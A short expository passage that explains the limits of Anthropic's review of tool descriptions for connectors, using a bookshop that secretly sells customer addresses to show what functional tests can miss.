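Anthropic's rules require each description to match the tool's actual behaviour. Anthropic scans every submission automatically, and people also run a functional test of each tool in the connectors it selects for closer review. These tests can catch a mislabelled delete tool, because the tester can see that the file has gone. But a tester who buys *Emma* from the bookshop gets a receipt and a book whether or not the shop then passes the address to an advertiser. Anthropic could remove the shop for a false description once the sale of addresses came to light, though the evidence would have to come from a former employee, a regulator or a customer who became suspicious about their mail.
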